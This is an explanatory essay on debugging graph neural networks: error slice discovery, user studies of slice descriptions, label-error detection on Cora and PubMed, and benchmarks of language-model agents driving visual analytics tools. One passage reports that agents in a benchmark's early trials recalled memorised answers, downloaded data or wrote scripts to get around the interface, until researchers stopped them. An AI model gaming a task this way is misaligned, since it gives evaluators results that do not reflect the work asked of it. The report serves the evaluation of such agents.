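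*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) sets two conditions for a slice. Its members should be as coherent as possible, so that a person can interpret them, and their average loss must exceed the overall average by a chosen margin $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S = 1] > \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \epsilon$$

$S$ is 1 for members of the slice, and $\ell$ is the loss, which can be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. If a GCN misclassifies 18.5% of Cora's test papers and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a cluster of 50 papers with 20 errors (40%) qualifies, but one with 15 errors (30%) doesn't. The search needs labelled nodes from outside the training set, because a deep model may fit its training data so well that few errors remain.

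A simple version for node embeddings would work as follows:

1. Save the embeddings of the held-out nodes and mark each node as correct ($e_i = 0$) or wrong ($e_i = 1$).
2. Cluster the nodes with a distance that counts both the embedding and the errors, such as $D^2(i,j) = \|h_i - h_j\|^2 + \gamma\,(e_i - e_j)^2$.
3. Discard tiny clusters and sort the rest by error rate.
4. Read the nodes in the worst clusters and describe what they have in common.
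5. Collect other nodes that fit the description and check whether the GNN does badly on them too.

The setting $\gamma$ can change which papers are grouped together. Suppose that paper P is at (0, 0), Q at (1, 0) and R at (3, 0), and that the GCN classifies only Q correctly. With $\gamma = 0$, P is grouped with Q, because the squared distance to Q is 1 and the squared distance to R is 9. With $\gamma = 10$, the squared distance to Q becomes 11, so P is grouped with R instead. P's cluster now has a higher error rate, but only because it no longer includes Q, the correctly classified paper nearer to P.

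The clusters also depend on the choice of embedding. In a GNN's final layer, a misclassified theory paper lies among the papers of its predicted topic, so the clusters would mostly show which topics the model confuses, which a table of errors already shows. An embedding of the papers' words, or one computed from the citations alone, could group the errors by something less obvious, although a bad slice found from citations may be just one neighbourhood of the citation graph.

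*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) presents InfEmbed, a method that groups errors by their likely cause. It estimates how each training example affected each prediction, then clusters the predictions that the same examples influenced. For the camera products that GNNLens's user studied, InfEmbed might have grouped the misclassified class 7 products with the training products that led the GCN to misclassify them. The user would still have to work out which features of those training products were responsible.

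### Describing a slice correctly

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slices. They used photographs rather than graphs, and checked the participants' conclusions against other data.

Their model detected objects in everyday photographs. They chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and ran two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, on each. Both methods cluster images using an embedding and the model's errors. As a baseline, they also picked misclassified images at random. They took four slices per object from each of these three sources, for a total of 60.

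The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices of up to 20 images and didn't know which method had produced each slice. For each slice, they described one group on which they thought the model did worse, marked the images that fitted the description, and rated how hard the description was to write.

To check the 180 descriptions, the researchers searched the dataset for other images that matched each one. They found at least 15 such images for 136 of the descriptions. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object overall.

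| Source of the slice | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the baseline of random errors, and more of the images matched their descriptions. But 39% of their descriptions of these slices named groups on which the model didn't do much worse. Only Domino's slices led to correct descriptions significantly more often than the baseline.

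Descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods pick out the errors within a group and leave out its successes, as in the example with P, Q and R. If a model detects 70% of all airplanes and also 70% of 200 airplanes photographed in snow, it misses 60 of the airplanes in snow. A slice with 18 of these misses and two successes would have an accuracy of 10%. People would probably describe the slice as "airplanes in snow", even though the model detects airplanes in snow as well as it detects airplanes overall.

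The participants also disagreed with each other. Three people described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, while for 30% they gave three different descriptions.

Some of the "incorrect" descriptions may have been partly right, because a group with accuracy 15 points below average still failed the test. The accuracy estimates are also noisy, as the standard error with 15 images can be as high as 13 points. These problems affect the exact percentages more than the comparison between methods, since all the descriptions went through the same test.

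This makes the fifth step of the search essential for a GNN. If a slice of Cora papers seems to be about robot navigation, the developer should find every held-out paper on robot navigation, including those the GCN got right, before concluding anything.

### Who builds the explanation?

Lu and colleagues criticise visual tools, including EmbeddingVis, CorGIE and GNNLens, for giving users plenty of evidence but leaving them to construct their own explanations. Users may then reach different explanations, and it is hard to tell which are valid. GNNAnatomy instead identifies a graphlet for each class or selected group, so two people who select the same graphs get the same explanation.

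The criticism is fair, but it also applies to many automatic methods. Someone has to interpret the list of nodes in a slice or the number a probe produces. The disagreement in Johnson's study arose with automatic methods, from identical sets of images. GNNAnatomy also lets users choose the group to explain, so two analysts who draw different loops on its plot may get different graphlets.

Automation makes disagreements easier to settle. If one analyst describes a saved slice as "papers with few citations" and another describes it as "papers on robotics", a program can calculate the error rate for the papers that fit each description and for those that fit only one. The analysts could do the same with a focal group from CorGIE if they wrote their explanations as rules.

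### Would software have found the mislabelled papers?

With GNNLens, an expert found four papers in Cora-ML that were probably mislabelled. A simple program could have listed every paper whose label differs from the GNN's prediction. That list would have included all four, but also about 385 others.

A label-error detector tries to put the likely mistakes at the top. Li, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *GraphCleaner*, built one for graphs. It uses a trained GNN and works in three steps:

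1. Estimate which labels people tend to confuse, from validation nodes where the GNN confidently disagrees with the label.
2. Change the labels of half the validation nodes in line with those confusions, which gives examples of known mistakes.
3. Train a small neural network to recognise the changed labels, then use it to score the test nodes.

The network looks at how well a node's label agrees with the GNN's prediction for the node, with the predictions for its neighbours, and with the neighbours' labels. Here are invented scores for three papers, where 1 means full agreement:

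| Paper | Own prediction | Neighbours' predictions | Neighbours' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Label changed in step 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The paper on Boltzmann chains | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The GNN's predictions suggest that the Boltzmann paper's label is wrong, but three of its neighbours have the same wrong label, which makes the label look correct. GraphCleaner is trained on few such cases. When it changes a node's label in step 2, it keeps the neighbours' original labels by design, so its training includes neighbouring mistakes only if they were already in the data. It would probably have given the four papers fairly high scores, but perhaps not high enough to put them at the top of the list.

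Li and colleagues tested the detector with planted mistakes. When they randomly changed 10% of Cora's labels, the detector's F1 score was 0.79, against 0.56 for the next best method. When they changed 2.5%, which is closer to the error rate of a typical dataset, the scores were 0.45 and 0.40. They then ran the detector on the original labels of four citation datasets, including Cora, and read the 30 papers with the highest detector scores in each. They judged 39% of these papers to be clearly or probably mislabelled, with the highest share in PubMed.

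These figures allow a rough comparison of costs. Suppose that checking a paper takes five minutes and that a session with GNNLens takes two hours:

| Route | Papers to read | Time | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every disagreement with the GNN | 389 | 32 hours | All four papers, and any other wrong label that the GNN disagrees with |
| The top 30 from a detector | 30 | 2.5 hours | About 12 wrong labels at the average rate, perhaps without these four |
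| A session with GNNLens | A few | 2 hours | These four, and a rule for finding similar ones |

The detector is the better starting point for someone who mainly wants to correct labels. The GNNLens session required an expert and two extra models, but it led to the expert's rule about three telltale words. A detector's list doesn't contain such a rule, although someone reading the list may think of one.

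GraphCleaner also lets the developer limit the share of correct labels it flags, if the overall rate of wrong labels is known. Even with a low limit, most flags can be false alarms when few labels are wrong. For example, if 2,700 labels are correct and 100 are wrong, a 5% limit allows 135 false alarms. Even if the detector catches all 100 mistakes, more than half the papers it flags could be correctly labeled.

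Correcting labels without human review is riskier. GraphCleaner's suggested label was right for 75% of the clearly mislabelled Cora papers. *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution* (2026) trains a GCN on the nodes whose labels appear correct and uses it to relabel the others. On Cora, this greatly improved accuracy when many labels were wrong but made little difference when few were.

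Language models could read the flagged papers, but they also make mistakes. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers on Cora-ML as a source of realistic label noise. Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, found that such errors cluster in certain regions of the data, even within one class. A language model that is right about 95% of a random sample could still be unreliable on the borderline papers that a detector flags.

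Li and colleagues found the largest problem by looking up PubMed's papers in the original database, not by using a detector or a display. Of the 19,717 papers, 1,295 belonged to two or three of the dataset's classes, and the dataset's creators had kept whichever class came first alphabetically. Another 71 papers no longer belonged to any of the classes. Removing all these papers from the test set raised a GCN's accuracy from 86.71% to 89.11%, so it is worth finding out how a dataset was made before running anything on it.

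### Tools that suggest groups

Some tools let a program propose groups and a person judge them. Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019) built an early one, FairVis, to find groups of people that a model treats badly. Combining traits such as race, sex and age quickly produces too many groups to check by hand.

FairVis clusters the people in a dataset by their traits with k-means, a standard method in which the user chooses the number of clusters. It then describes each cluster by the traits that vary least within it, as measured by entropy. If a cluster is 99% male, the entropy for sex is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split, so "male" goes near the top of the description. The user can sort the clusters by accuracy or another measure, look at the worst ones, and compare each with similar groups.

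The clusters don't depend on the model's errors, so they include people for whom the model works well. This avoids the distortion that Johnson and colleagues suspected in slice discovery, but a cluster may mix a group for whom the model works poorly with one for whom it works well. For a GNN, a tool could cluster the node embeddings in the same way, describe each cluster by its most typical words and communities, and use linked views to show the clusters where the model performs worst.

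SemSlicer, which Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) present in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, helps with the next step, testing a description. It uses a language model to find every text that fits a phrase the user chooses. The researchers looked at 20 popular evaluation projects and found that developers almost always defined slices by existing columns or simple rules such as text length. With SemSlicer, a GNN developer could ask for all papers about robot navigation, including those that never use the word "robot". The developer would need the original texts, because Cora's zeros and ones aren't enough.

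### Language-model agents at the controls

In newer systems, a language-model agent operates the interface. *ProactiveVA* (2025) monitors for signs that the user needs help, then explores the data on its own. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) sorts agents by role, such as making charts or giving recommendations.

In *VACP*, Stähle, Gyarmati and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can use linked views. They gave four models 15 tasks across five interfaces, including linked weather charts and a map of flights between airports. The tasks involved brushing, filtering and looking up values, and each had one correct answer. When the agents worked from screenshots and the page's code, they succeeded in 28% to 73% of the runs, depending on the model. With a structured description of the display and direct commands for each action, but no screenshots,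 they succeeded in 97%. Seven people completed 86% of an earlier version of the tasks, in which some wording was ambiguous.

So the agents did best without the picture. In early trials, they also recalled answers about well-known datasets, downloaded the data, or wrote Python scripts to avoid the interface, and the researchers had to stop them. A script is acceptable for a developer who wants to find faults. Recall is a bigger concern because Cora is one of the best-known graph datasets, and an agent might report the dataset's published flaws without examining the model.

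Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WidgetVA*, included open-ended tasks as well. They defend the use of an interface on the grounds that a person can follow the agent's steps, correct them and continue from the same view. Their benchmark has 608 tasks with two to six linked views. These are the average answer scores, out of 100, for GPT-5.6-Luna with the most support and for two people who did a tenth of the tasks:

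| Task | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Specific question, with the steps given | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| Specific question, without the steps | 81.6 | 91.7 |
| Find something noteworthy, with the steps given | 36.9 | 26.3 |
| Find something noteworthy, without the steps | 35.3 | 33.9 |

The human results cover about 15 tasks per row, so many of these differences could be chance. The drop between specific and open-ended tasks is much larger, and it affects people as well as the agent. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which compares each answer with a list of findings by human annotators. An answer loses points for a true and useful finding that isn't on the list.

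People browse embeddings mainly for open-ended tasks, so those tasks most need better tests. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), which also gives agents structured access to charts, scored them only on yes-or-no questions. None of these tests used a GNN's embeddings. Chen and colleagues also didn't test an agent with only the raw data and the ability to write code. Adding two groups to the test with planted faults, agents with a visual tool and agents with only code, would show whether the interface helps agents find the faults.

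One clear advantage of agents over people is that a log can include every group they look at, even those they dismiss. But the correction for multiple comparisons will often be severe, because an agent can look at hundreds of groups in the time a person needs for ten.

### Which method to run first

The best starting point depends on what the developer already suspects and which data are available. A sensible order is:

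1. **Reserve some data.** Set aside a few whole communities of labelled nodes and don't look at them until step 7.
2. **Run the cheap checks.** Find out where the labels came from. Count errors by class and by number of neighbours, and list isolated nodes and duplicate records. This takes a script and perhaps an hour.
3. **If there is a specific question, test it directly.** Use a script for a question about errors, such as whether nodes far from the training set do worse. Use a probe, with an untrained GNN for comparison, to find out whether the embedding contains a property such as gender.
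4. **If the labels may be wrong, run a label-error detector.** Read the top 30 nodes, and a few random ones to see how common mistakes are in general. Do this before searching for slices, or the worst slices may turn out to be groups of wrong labels.
5. **If there are many errors and no explanation, run slice discovery.** Open the worst slices in a visual tool next to similar nodes that the GNN classified correctly.
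6. **If there are no labels, or the graph itself may be faulty, start with the visual tool.** An error search can't run without labels, and it won't notice an edge that crosses Wales unless the edge spoils a prediction. Browsing is also the best use of any time left after the other steps.
7. **Turn every suspicion into a rule.** Apply the rule to the reserved nodes and count how often the GNN fails on those that fit and those that don't. If the difference holds up, edit the graph or retrain the model to test the cause.

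For Cora, most developers should begin with steps 2 and 4, because the dataset is small, the papers are readable and some of the labels are doubtful. For a new recommender with millions of users and no labels except the links, developers will probably find more in the first afternoon by running a script that lists unusual users, then closely inspecting the neighbourhoods of a few dozen of them.
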